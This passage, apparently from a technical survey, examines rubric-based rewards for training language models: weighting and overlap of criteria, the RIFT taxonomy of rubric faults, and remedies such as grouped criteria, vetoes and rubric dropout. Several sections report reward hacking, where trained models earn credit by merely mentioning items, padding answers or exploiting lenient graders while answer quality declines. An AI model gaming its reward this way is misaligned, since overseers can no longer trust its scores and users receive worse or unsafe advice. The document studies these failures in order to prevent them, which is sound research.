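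Suppose the warfarin rubric had four criteria with equal weights, and its author replaced "is appropriately empathetic" with five smaller criteria to make it easier to grade. If all eight criteria then had equal weights, empathy's share of the total weight would rise from 1/4 to 5/8.

| Answer | Score before the split | Score after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all the medical advice but shows no empathy | 0.75 | 0.375 |
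| Shows every form of empathy but gives no medical advice | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The useless answer now scores higher than the useful one, although the rubric's author only wanted to make empathy easier to check. Splitting a criterion this way generally shifts weight toward topics whose parts are easy to list, which aren't necessarily the topics that matter most.

Splitting a criterion doesn't shift weight between topics if the rubric's author divides the original points among the pieces, as Dixit and Hosseini did in their experiment. The author may also want the extra weight, if the five pieces are five facts the user needs. And a topic's weight doesn't affect a ranking if all the answers do equally well on it, which is common in training. In the groups of eight answers that Yazdani and colleagues studied, between 52 and 81 percent of criteria received the same verdict for every answer.

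Otherwise, the author can renormalize the weights by topic, first choosing each topic's share of the score and then dividing it among that topic's criteria. If empathy should count for a quarter of the score, each of its five criteria gets a weight of 0.05, and the two answers in the table again score 0.75 and 0.25. The five criteria still allow partial credit, so an answer with some empathy may score differently than it did under the original criterion.

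This repair depends on a sensible list of topics, and some criteria fit more than one. "Warns about bleeding without frightening the user" could belong to either accuracy or empathy. The repair also doesn't fix overlap within a topic. If three of the five empathy criteria are rewordings of "acknowledges the fear", empathy as a whole has the right weight, but acknowledging fear takes up three fifths of it. Penalties need to be grouped by topic too. In Dhole and Agichtein's study, some rubrics rewarded advice to transfer a patient and also penalized leaving it out. Both criteria would have to go under one topic, or the same advice would count twice.

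Some developers keep overlapping criteria on purpose. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system in which language models write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles. The system deletes a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one. The reasoning is that when several roles independently raise a point, it is probably important, and merging their criteria would discard that information. Asking a model to merge them could also introduce new errors. The first argument is fair if the roles are independent, because repeats then work like votes. It is weaker if one model plays every role, because the model may repeat a familiar point in each one. Either way, a topic's weight depends on how many roles the developer included.

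### Editing an answer to see which verdicts move

Similar wording is an unreliable sign of overlap, since two criteria can look different and still depend on the same sentence in an answer. Correlated verdicts are also unreliable, because good answers tend to meet many criteria at once. In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Amazon tested for overlap more directly, using a method they call Interventional Transfer. They change an answer so that it passes or fails one criterion, then check which other verdicts change.

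The study used 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of its seven themes. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then made the smallest edit that would reverse the verdict on a chosen criterion. Every edit started from the original answer, and the model was shown only the criterion whose verdict it was meant to reverse. Gemini 3.8 Flash then graded each edited answer three times against the whole rubric, and the majority verdict counted.

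The researchers counted the edited criterion as redundant if other criteria in the same rubric changed in the same direction. In the physicians' rubrics, 53 percent of the criteria that the original answer passed were redundant, as were 29 percent of those it failed. Rubrics written by three language models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5) were less redundant. The prompt for those models called for atomic criteria, no two of which should measure the same thing.

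These percentages probably overstate how often criteria duplicate each other. The grader judged the whole rubric in one request, so some verdicts may have changed through interference or chance. If each of ten other criteria had a 2 percent chance of changing in the counted direction, about 18 percent of edits would change at least one. Grading paraphrases of the same answers would show how often verdicts change for these reasons.

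An edit can also change the verdict on a second criterion when the two criteria are related but not redundant. Suppose one criterion requires a warning about bleeding and another requires a list of symptoms of bleeding. Removing every mention of bleeding makes an answer fail both, but an answer could easily include the warning and omit the symptoms, so the second criterion adds information.

Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers to pass or fail every criterion in one rubric, then measured how the edited answers did on a different rubric for the same question. Answers edited to fail the physicians' rubric also failed 40 to 65 percent of the criteria they had previously passed in the generated rubrics. Answers edited to fail a generated rubric also failed 55 to 70 percent of the criteria they had previously passed in the physicians' rubric.

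Editing answers to pass a generated rubric hardly improved them on the physicians' rubric. Edits made to pass Claude Opus 5's rubric gained 11 percent of the physicians' criteria that the original answer had failed, and the gains from the other two generated rubrics were not clearly above zero. Yet all three had looked moderately good on the usual measures, which compare the wording of criteria or correlate the scores of unedited answers. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics are better for detecting that a model has got worse than as a target for improving it.

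The size of the edits explains some of this asymmetry. Making one criterion fail changed about 60 words on average, while making one pass changed about 30. An answer edited to fail a whole generated rubric kept 42 percent of its original length. Cutting that much would probably make an answer fail a large share of the physicians' criteria, whatever the deleted text was about. GPT-5.6-Terra, the editor, was told to keep the length as close to the original as possible, so the result depends partly on how well it followed that instruction.

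Edit size may not be the whole explanation. A language model rated how closely each generated criterion matched a physician's criterion, on a scale from 0 to 9. Criteria that the answer already passed averaged about 4.5, and those it failed averaged about 3.5. Generated criteria seem to match physicians' criteria more closely on the obvious contents of an answer, which a good chatbot already includes, than on what else the answer should say.

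Other models might give different results, since each model edited its own answers. Skalnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with several other models and found the same asymmetry in most, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. A fairer test would have one editor revise every model's answers and match the size of the edits in both directions.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, a paper from Snorkel AI, presents RIFT, a taxonomy of nine rubric failures that include overlap and bad weights. To build it, experts wrote 255 comments on 85 rubrics, GPT-5.2 proposed categories, and the experts revised those categories.

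| Fault | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words such as "clear" have no stated standard |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader has to check a fact without a reference or procedure |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires |
| Rigid | A criterion is stricter or narrower than the task |
| Redundant | Two or more criteria score the same behavior |
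| Hackable | An answer can get full marks by inflating surface features |
| Misaligned | A criterion grades the wrong objective or assumes something false |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Points for minor features make up for failing the main requirement |

The RIFT appendix defines a non-atomic item as one that "bundles multiple independently scorable requirements with no partial-credit rule or separable sub-scores". This is narrower than the logical test of atomicity, which treats any bundle of requirements as compound. Under the RIFT definition, "names the drug, the dose and the interval" is acceptable if the rubric gives one point for each. The definition therefore depends more on whether partial credit is lost than on how many requirements a sentence contains.

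To find redundant criteria, the appendix suggests removing one and asking whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. If only the distribution of points has changed, the criterion was redundant. By this test, "Clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "writing is easy to understand", at 5 points each, are redundant with one another. Criteria are not redundant just because one depends on another. For example, a file has to be valid JSON, a common data format, before anyone can check that it contains the right fields, but a valid file can still have the wrong fields. Interventional Transfer would often flag such a pair, because a file with broken formatting fails both criteria.

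The researchers then introduced faults into 60 good rubrics written by experts to see whether measurements could detect each fault. Half of the rubrics were for professional tasks and half for command-line work. For eight of the faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a simple program corrupted half of the criteria in every rubric, which gave 480 versions. Another 240 versions, based on 15 of the rubrics, had a quarter or three quarters of their criteria corrupted. The researchers tested bad weighting separately, because it leaves the text of the criteria unchanged.

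They measured each version with 17 signals, such as the number of criteria and their relevance to the task. A simple classifier used the changes in these signals from the undamaged original to identify the fault correctly 75.0 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was correct 56.7 percent of the time. The comparison favors the classifier, because Claude was shown only one version of each rubric and also had to consider that it might have no fault.

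Merging criteria made rubrics look more relevant. For one of the signals, simulated experts rate how well each criterion serves each of the task's objectives, and the ratings are combined into a score for each criterion, then averaged across the rubric. Suppose a task has two equally important objectives, and each of two criteria fully serves one of them. Each criterion scores 0.5, so the average is 0.5. Merging them leaves one criterion that serves both objectives and scores 1. The average doubles even though the rubric covers the same content, and the grader can no longer give partial credit. In the experiment, merging raised this signal by 1.5 standard deviations of the change. Optimizing a rubric generator for high average relevance would therefore encourage bundled criteria.

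To check the weights, the researchers simulated a panel of five experts for each task by giving GPT-5.5 one-line professional profiles. The panel voted on whether each criterion was essential. Twelve rubrics could not be compared because their votes did not vary. In 10 of the other 48, points and votes were negatively correlated, meaning that the panel tended to consider criteria with more points less essential.

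Those 10 rubrics are not necessarily wrong. Human experts wrote them, and the panel that disagreed with them was a language model. With only five votes per criterion, some negative correlations would also occur by chance, especially since the average correlation was a weak 0.195. But the result gives rubric authors a reason to check their weights. On average, an answer could fail one criterion that the panel considered essential and still keep as much as 95 percent of the points. Long rubrics make this more likely, because each criterion is worth less.

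### Two proposals for better weights

Two papers from October 2026 propose ways to set weights automatically. Yang and colleagues address the problem that some criteria matter more than others. In one of their examples, about longer hours, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. With equal weights, a less informative answer scores higher because the recommendation it makes meets three overlapping criteria.

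Their method compares criteria in pairs. GPT-4.1 reads the question and the rubric and decides which of two criteria is more important, or that neither is. It compares every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counts only if both decisions agree. The program enters a fixed ratio, such as 2, for the more important criterion and 1/2 for the other, or 1 for each if there is no clear preference. These ratios form a square matrix M, and the weights w come from its principal eigenvector:

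**M × w = λ × w**

Here λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the weights add up to 1. If A is more important than B and C, which are equally important, a ratio of 2 gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Comparisons can contradict each other, as when A is ranked above B, B above C and C above A. For K criteria, λ equals K if all the ratios are consistent and is larger if they aren't. When the inconsistency is too great, the model is given its earlier decisions and reasons and repeats the comparisons.

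On six sets of paired answers, this method picked the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights. It outperformed the weighting step from Shen and colleagues' system, which gives correlated criteria less weight, by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have helped their method. Training with these weights raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 16.7 to 23.5 percent, while training with equal weights raised it to 19.1 percent. A 30-criterion rubric needs 870 comparisons per round, but the developer makes them only once per question.

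The method handles unequal importance better than overlap, because comparing criteria two at a time can't show how many times a topic appears in the list. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion and three near-copies of a minor one. If the essential criterion is rated twice as important as each copy, it gets a weight of 0.4 and each copy gets 0.2. An answer that meets only the copies then scores 0.6, while an answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.4. A ratio above 3 would reverse the order, but with five copies the ratio would have to be above 5.

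Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, base the weights on how reliable each verdict is. In their example, an anxious person is preparing for an interview, and a grader wrongly credits a curt answer with an empathetic tone. That one mistake is enough to rank the curt answer above a kinder one.

To find unreliable verdicts, the method has the grader judge each criterion under six differently worded prompts with the same meaning. If all six verdicts agree, the grader's confidence is probably high. If they split four to two, the majority verdict stands but should count for less. To set its weight, the method uses about 2,000 criteria with known correct verdicts. For each of these, it measures the distance between the correct verdict (0 or 1) and the average of the grader's six verdicts. The weight of a new verdict is roughly the share of these distances that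 are at least as large as the distance between the new verdict and its own six-prompt average.

A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0, so its weight is 1 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. A four-to-two verdict has a distance of 1/3, and its weight would be about 0.2 if 20 percent of the known cases had a distance at least that large. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to put limits on how often a procedure goes wrong. Here it guarantees that a verdict will rarely be both correct and given a very low weight, provided the new cases resemble the labeled ones.

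Across five benchmarks, three graders chose the better answer 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points more often with these weights than with equal weights. Qwen3 8B trained with these weights had a win rate of 76.5 percent on Arena-Hard, a test of general chatbot answers, compared with 61.9 percent when trained with equal weights. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 65.7 percent compared with 55.1 percent. Pan and colleagues note that training can shift the answers away from the labeled examples, which would weaken the guarantee.

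These gains are larger than those from comparing importance, though the two studies used different graders and the conformal method also takes a majority vote over six prompts. But a criterion that can be judged reliably isn't necessarily important. "Names paracetamol" would probably get the same verdict under every prompt, while "is appropriately empathetic" might not, so empathy would lose weight because it is hard to judge. Near-duplicate criteria that are easy to judge would all keep their full weight. The weights also vary from answer to answer, so two answers to the same question can be scored under different weights, and the rubric's author would have chosen neither set.

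## What a model learns from a reward made of parts

Better weights change how much each criterion counts, but the reward is usually still a sum. Training pushes a model toward whatever raises that sum, including answers that meet many low-weight criteria but get the main thing wrong.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards

Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, and one answer meets 28 of them while another meets 15. Mehta and colleagues use this example to explain why small criteria help training. If the reward is the fraction of criteria met, the answers get 0.93 and 0.50, and training favors the first. An all-pass reward instead multiplies the verdicts:

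**all-pass reward = verdict 1 × verdict 2 × … × verdict K**

A single unmet criterion makes the product 0, so both answers count as failures.

The table shows how quickly a model's chance of meeting every criterion falls as criteria are added, if it meets each one 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the reward is the fraction of criteria met, the model's average reward is 0.9 in every row.

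| Number of criteria | Chance that one answer passes all | Chance that at least one of eight answers passes all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The last column matters because training usually compares several answers to the same question. If all eight answers fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. With 30 criteria, this would happen about 71 percent of the time. Real verdicts are correlated, so answers pass every criterion more often than this calculation assumes. Still, in June 2026 the best model on the ComplexConstraints benchmark met every criterion on only 40.4 percent of tasks.

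Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, propose an all-pass reward for tasks that a program can't check. They acknowledge that it is "exponentially sparse" and didn't train a model with it. Its advantage is that it is stricter than a fraction-met reward, which still gives 0.97 to an answer that meets 29 of 30 equally weighted criteria and misses only the bleeding warning.

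### The ComplexConstraints training run

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 ComplexConstraints tasks. The reward was the fraction of criteria that GPT-5-mini judged to be met. On held-out tasks from the same collection, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger scored 73.9 percent without this training.

The trained model was also tested on two benchmarks written by other teams. Both score each task as pass or fail, without the partial credit that the training reward gave.

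| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| AdvancedIF, following standing instructions from a developer | 22.5 | 34.9 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| MultiChallenge, retaining instructions over a conversation | 23.6 | 45.7 |

Every training task was a single message, yet the model improved most at remembering instructions over a conversation. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one at a time. In a second experiment, rubric rewards also improved GLM 4.6, a larger model that operates software tools. After it trained on simulated customer support, its score on a separate retail service test rose from 68.7 to 76.1 percent.

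This is good evidence that a reward made of many small criteria can teach something useful. It doesn't show that the criteria worked because they were small, since Mehta and colleagues didn't train another model on the same tasks with coarser criteria or an overall score. They also trained the small model only once. To check for gaming, they read some pairs of answers from before and after training and saw no systematic decline in quality. Other studies measured quality throughout training and did find a decline.

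### Four ways a sum can go wrong

Suppose a chatbot answers the warfarin question like this:

> I understand why you're worried. Ibuprofen does raise the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin, and paracetamol is a safer alternative. But your back clearly hurts a lot, so go ahead and take ibuprofen for a few days.

The reply states the bleeding risk, so it meets criterion A. It also meets C by naming paracetamol and probably D with its sympathetic opening, for a total of 0.7. A reply that says only "Please don't take any ibuprofen until you've spoken to your pharmacist" scores 0.3. Training on these scores would push the model toward the first reply, which is the dangerous one.

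This can involve four separate failures:

- **Credit for mention without correct use.** The reply earns A for stating the risk, although it then ignores the risk in its advice.
- **Credit for a confidently wrong whole.** The reply earns most of the points, although anyone who follows it may be harmed.
- **Neglect of how the parts fit together.** A warning buried under two pages of advice about posture earns as much as one in the first line.
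- **Drift toward whatever is easiest to check.** A model can learn to name paracetamol long before it learns to recognize a user who needs urgent care.

These problems need different fixes. Rewording criterion A to cover what the whole reply tells the user would keep a model from earning the point with a mere mention, but it wouldn't make the model move a buried warning to the top or stop it from earning easier points elsewhere.

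The drift follows from the arithmetic of the sum. On average, the reward equals

**expected reward = sum of (share of the weight × chance of meeting the criterion)**

If two criteria each carry 5 percent of the weight, raising the chance of meeting either one by ten percentage points adds 0.005 to the expected reward, even if one requires a correct medical decision and the other a reminder to drink water. The reminder is easier to learn, so the model will probably learn it first.

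*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured these incentives before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how three rewards changed. The first was the standard weighted sum of criteria. The second grouped the same criteria and gave a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it. The third, ProRubric, rewrote each group as one description and added a clause that cancels the group's credit for a failure such as delaying urgent care.

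| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about one point, so the smallest changes in the table mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward a lot, while deleting the most important advice barely lowered it. An answer that did both would probably gain reward overall. Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the advice still didn't lower the reward much, perhaps because many of the groups were already failing.

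### Higher scores and worse answers

The same study then trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' general consensus criteria, which played no part in training. One of these criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so they are still rubric scores from a language model.

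With the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time.

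| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Neither shortening the answers by 42 percent nor changing the weights helped much. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, even though their wording was identical to that in the summed version. This is strong evidence that adding up separate verdicts caused some of the loss.

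Grouping makes the value of meeting one criterion depend on whether the model also meets the others in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model has a 50 percent chance of meeting each of the first two. Learning to meet the third then adds only 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of the group's weight to the expected reward. If the model already meets the first two every time, the same improvement adds the full weight. The model therefore gains little from adding a stray fact but a lot from supplying the last missing piece of good advice.

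A strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. A version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit for each group scored 36.3 on appropriateness, and one that merged everything into a single group scored 36.9. In the single-group version, all eight answers to a question received the same reward about two thirds of the time, so the model learned nothing from most questions. Coverage was also slightly lower.

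None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to the sum over groups, which still rewards added material. But the single-group version has no such sum and did no better. Another likely cause is that the rubrics leave out things that matter.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give evidence for that explanation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a fairly reliable grader, then used three stronger models to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they could not.

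The judges without a rubric also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The rubrics help explain this pattern, because about 90 percent of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. During training, the share of "contains" criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

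Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained each setup only once. Judges without a rubric aren't a reliable standard either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in science one preferred the untrained model 90 percent of the time and the other only 1 percent. In writing, both preferred the trained model and appropriateness rose by 16 points, so training on a weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse. Medicine may be especially vulnerable because its rubrics contain many criteria that an answer can meet by naming something.

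Both explanations can be true. Changing how the verdicts are combined can stop a model from giving up a vital criterion to meet several trivial ones, but it can't teach the model to avoid a fault that no criterion describes.

### One overall score from the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues had already compared summing verdicts on separate criteria with giving one overall score in July 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Each question had 7 to 20 criteria. In explicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini gave a verdict on each criterion, and a program added up the weighted verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the same grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

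Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond. Implicit aggregation produced the best results overall. Models trained with it achieved relative gains of up to 31 percent in medicine and 7 percent in science over models trained on an overall rating without a rubric. The researchers concluded that fixed weights give the developer more control but can be brittle.

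The written criteria were useful even though no program added them up. In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, a model scored 23.9 percent when trained on overall ratings made without a rubric, 34.8 percent when the grader could see the physicians' rubrics, and 35.9 percent when the grader could see generated rubrics based on reference answers. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked poorly, which suggests that a grader needs criteria that fit the question.

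A grader that reads the whole rubric can give a response a low score for dangerous advice even if it also mentions paracetamol. But the experiment doesn't show that this is why implicit aggregation did better. Under implicit aggregation, the grader considered the criteria together and also chose their weights, which researchers set in the other method. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to write whatever GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have done well on both. This problem is less likely to affect the GPQA results because the questions have known answers.

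The later result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is stronger because a different model graded the test. With one overall score, appropriateness was 36.7, about 11 points higher than with the sum. But in science, the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. A grader may struggle to weigh a long list at once when the criteria ask for detailed derivations.

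A single overall rating doesn't show why an answer lost points. A developer could use an overall score as the reward and keep separate verdicts on each criterion for diagnosis, but this would require more grading.

### When a model learns the grader's mistakes

The reward also depends on what the grader accepts as meeting a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes during training. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger judges rejected.

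With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. A better grader therefore reduces undeserved credit considerably but does not eliminate it.

The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistakes by type. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent, the grader credited something the answer had implied or left out. In the remaining 29 percent, the grader accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. In 33 percent of all the mistakes, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one.

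Developers have a practical reason to split many bundled criteria before training. Under HealthBench's rule, a half-met criterion earns nothing, but a lenient grader may give it full credit, and the model then earns nothing more for supplying the other half. Splitting wouldn't fix loose matching, though, and if the parts form a single claim, it would give the model more chances to earn credit for merely mentioning them.

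In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the same kind of gaming while training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on difficult HealthBench questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded its answers.

Both graders' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the graders can't explain this, because it wouldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

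Yang and colleagues suggest that a fixed rubric gives the model a stable target. If "well-organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, a model can learn to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and collect the points whatever the content. Their remedy is to hide part of the rubric from the reward at every step:

1. A program randomly drops about 30 or 50 percent of the criteria for each question but keeps at least three.
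2. It scores all the answers to that question on the criteria that remain.
3. At the next step, it makes a new random selection.

Every answer in a group must be scored on the same selected criteria. Otherwise one answer might be scored on the bleeding warning and another on its tone, and their rewards wouldn't be comparable.

The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the average taken late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

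| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. The peaks were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer who could recognize the peak might do at least as well by stopping training there. Recognizing the peak requires regular tests with a stronger grader, which in this study cost 20 times as much per word as the training grader.

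Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each is independently dropped 50 percent of the time, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that drops similar criteria as a block, which removes the habit's reward 50 percent of the time. This version improved Claude's scores further at the same dropout rate.

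Dropout also cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out, whatever the dropout rate, because averaged over many random selections it favors the same answers as the full rubric. It does make a shortcut that depends on one criterion less reliable.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training without running a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's instructions, have it write ten answers to each test question, and compare how likely the model is to write the same words with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to do what the rubric requires. In all four of their main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising, so it could not show when to stop.

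### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward can be wrong about most answers and still train a model well, provided it ranks the best ones correctly. The argument starts from a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The ideal trained model produces an answer with probability proportional to

**original probability × e^(reward / β)**

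β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β allows more drift. Because the reward is in an exponent, training concentrates the model's output on the highest-scoring answers. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before training and β is 0.1, about 63 percent of the trained model's answers come from the original top tenth, and less than 1 percent come from the original bottom half.

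Reward errors among the better half of answers therefore do much more harm than errors among the worse half. Here, an answer's true quality is the share of the original model's answers that it beats. With a perfect reward and β at 0.1, average quality after training is 0.90. If the reward reverses the order of the worse half, the average falls by only about 0.002. If it reverses the better half, the average falls to 0.60. In that case, allowing more drift would push the average toward 0.50, because training would increasingly favor answers of only average quality.

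This is a problem for checklists because good answers tend to meet most of the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training grader judged that the models met about 98 percent of the medical criteria late in training. The remaining differences in score may then come more from the grader's mistakes than from the quality of the answers. A list of easy criteria can distinguish a terrible answer about warfarin from a decent one, but give a decent answer and an excellent one the same score.

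Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the question alone. The rubrics scored the better answer higher in 66.2 percent of pairs from a weaker model. For pairs from a stronger model, the figure was only 40.3 percent, partly because a tie counted as a mistake.

GPT-4.1 then revised each rubric by comparing the two highest-scoring answers in a collection of strong ones. In one case, two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After four rounds, accuracy on the stronger model's answers rose to 49.2 percent.

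Revising the rubrics also improved training. On health questions, the model trained with the original rubrics beat a reference model 21.7 percent of the time. The model trained with rubrics revised over four rounds, using a varied set of strong answers, won 34.4 percent of the time, and its performance started declining later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, which may favor the method, but the HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

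The theory assumes that training finds the ideal trade-off, but real training only approximates it. Its practical advice is still sensible. More criteria help if they distinguish between answers that are already good, and a rubric writer can't know which criteria do that without reading good answers. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted average to keep their experiment simple, and they acknowledge that it isn't the best way to combine the verdicts.

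### Vetoes, gates and penalties

Some mistakes should outweigh everything else in an answer. Suppose the warfarin rubric subtracts 5 points for telling the user to take ibuprofen. The dangerous reply now earns 7 − 5 = 2 points, or 0.2, which is less than the cautious reply's 0.3. But if it adds "and mention it to your pharmacist first", a grader may also give it the 3 points for B, and it outscores the cautious reply again with 0.5. A long rubric has many more ways to offset a penalty.

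A veto prevents this. Tian and colleagues use one in V-Rubrics, their system for training models on questions about images. The reward combines the correctness of the final answer, a, with the weighted share of positive criteria met, s:

**reward = g × (α × a + (1 − α) × s)**

The number α sets the balance between the two. The gate g is normally 1 but becomes 0 if the grader confirms a mistake that the rubric lists as a pitfall. Under this rule, the dangerous warfarin reply would score 0, however many good points it added.

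Tian and colleagues report that adding rubric credit to a reward for correct final answers raised the average on one set of benchmarks from 66.25 to 67.74. A further version reached 68.04 by treating each criterion separately and crediting only the text up to the sentence that satisfied it. These comparisons don't isolate the veto's contribution.

A veto also makes the grader's mistakes more harmful. If a rubric has five pitfalls and the grader wrongly reports each one 3 percent of the time, about 14 percent of flawless answers will lose all credit. If every answer to a question makes the forbidden mistake, they all get 0, and training can't favor the least bad one. Vetoes are therefore best for a few serious errors that a grader can recognize reliably.

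A gate can also apply to part of a rubric. Suppose one criterion gives credit for the correct diagnosis and another for the treatment that follows from it. An answer with the wrong diagnosis shouldn't earn credit for describing that treatment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that Lv and colleagues call this problem "false credit propagation" and prevent it by recording which criteria depend on which. ProRubric's failure clauses are a simpler kind of gate, since each cancels the credit for one group. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

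Ordinary penalties have a mixed record. Mahmoud and colleagues found that most of the weight in rubrics rewards including content, which suggests that rubrics need more penalties. Yet Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving out the criteria about pitfalls made little difference, and in RubricHub, Li and colleagues found that penalty criteria hurt training. Grading errors may be part of the reason. Han and Kim's graders sometimes returned the opposite of the intended verdict on a negatively worded criterion, and in training such a mistake rewards the behavior the criterion was meant to prevent.

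Subtracting points for a mistake has the same effect as adding the same number of points for avoiding it, if training compares answers to one question and everything else in the formula stays fixed. Such training responds to the gap between scores, and subtracting 5 points for recommending ibuprofen creates the same 5-point gap as adding 5 for not recommending it. The two versions differ in a test, where an empty answer gets the 5 points for avoidance. They also differ if the developer raises all negative scores to 0, because under the penalty version, answers with one serious mistake may then tie with answers that have several.

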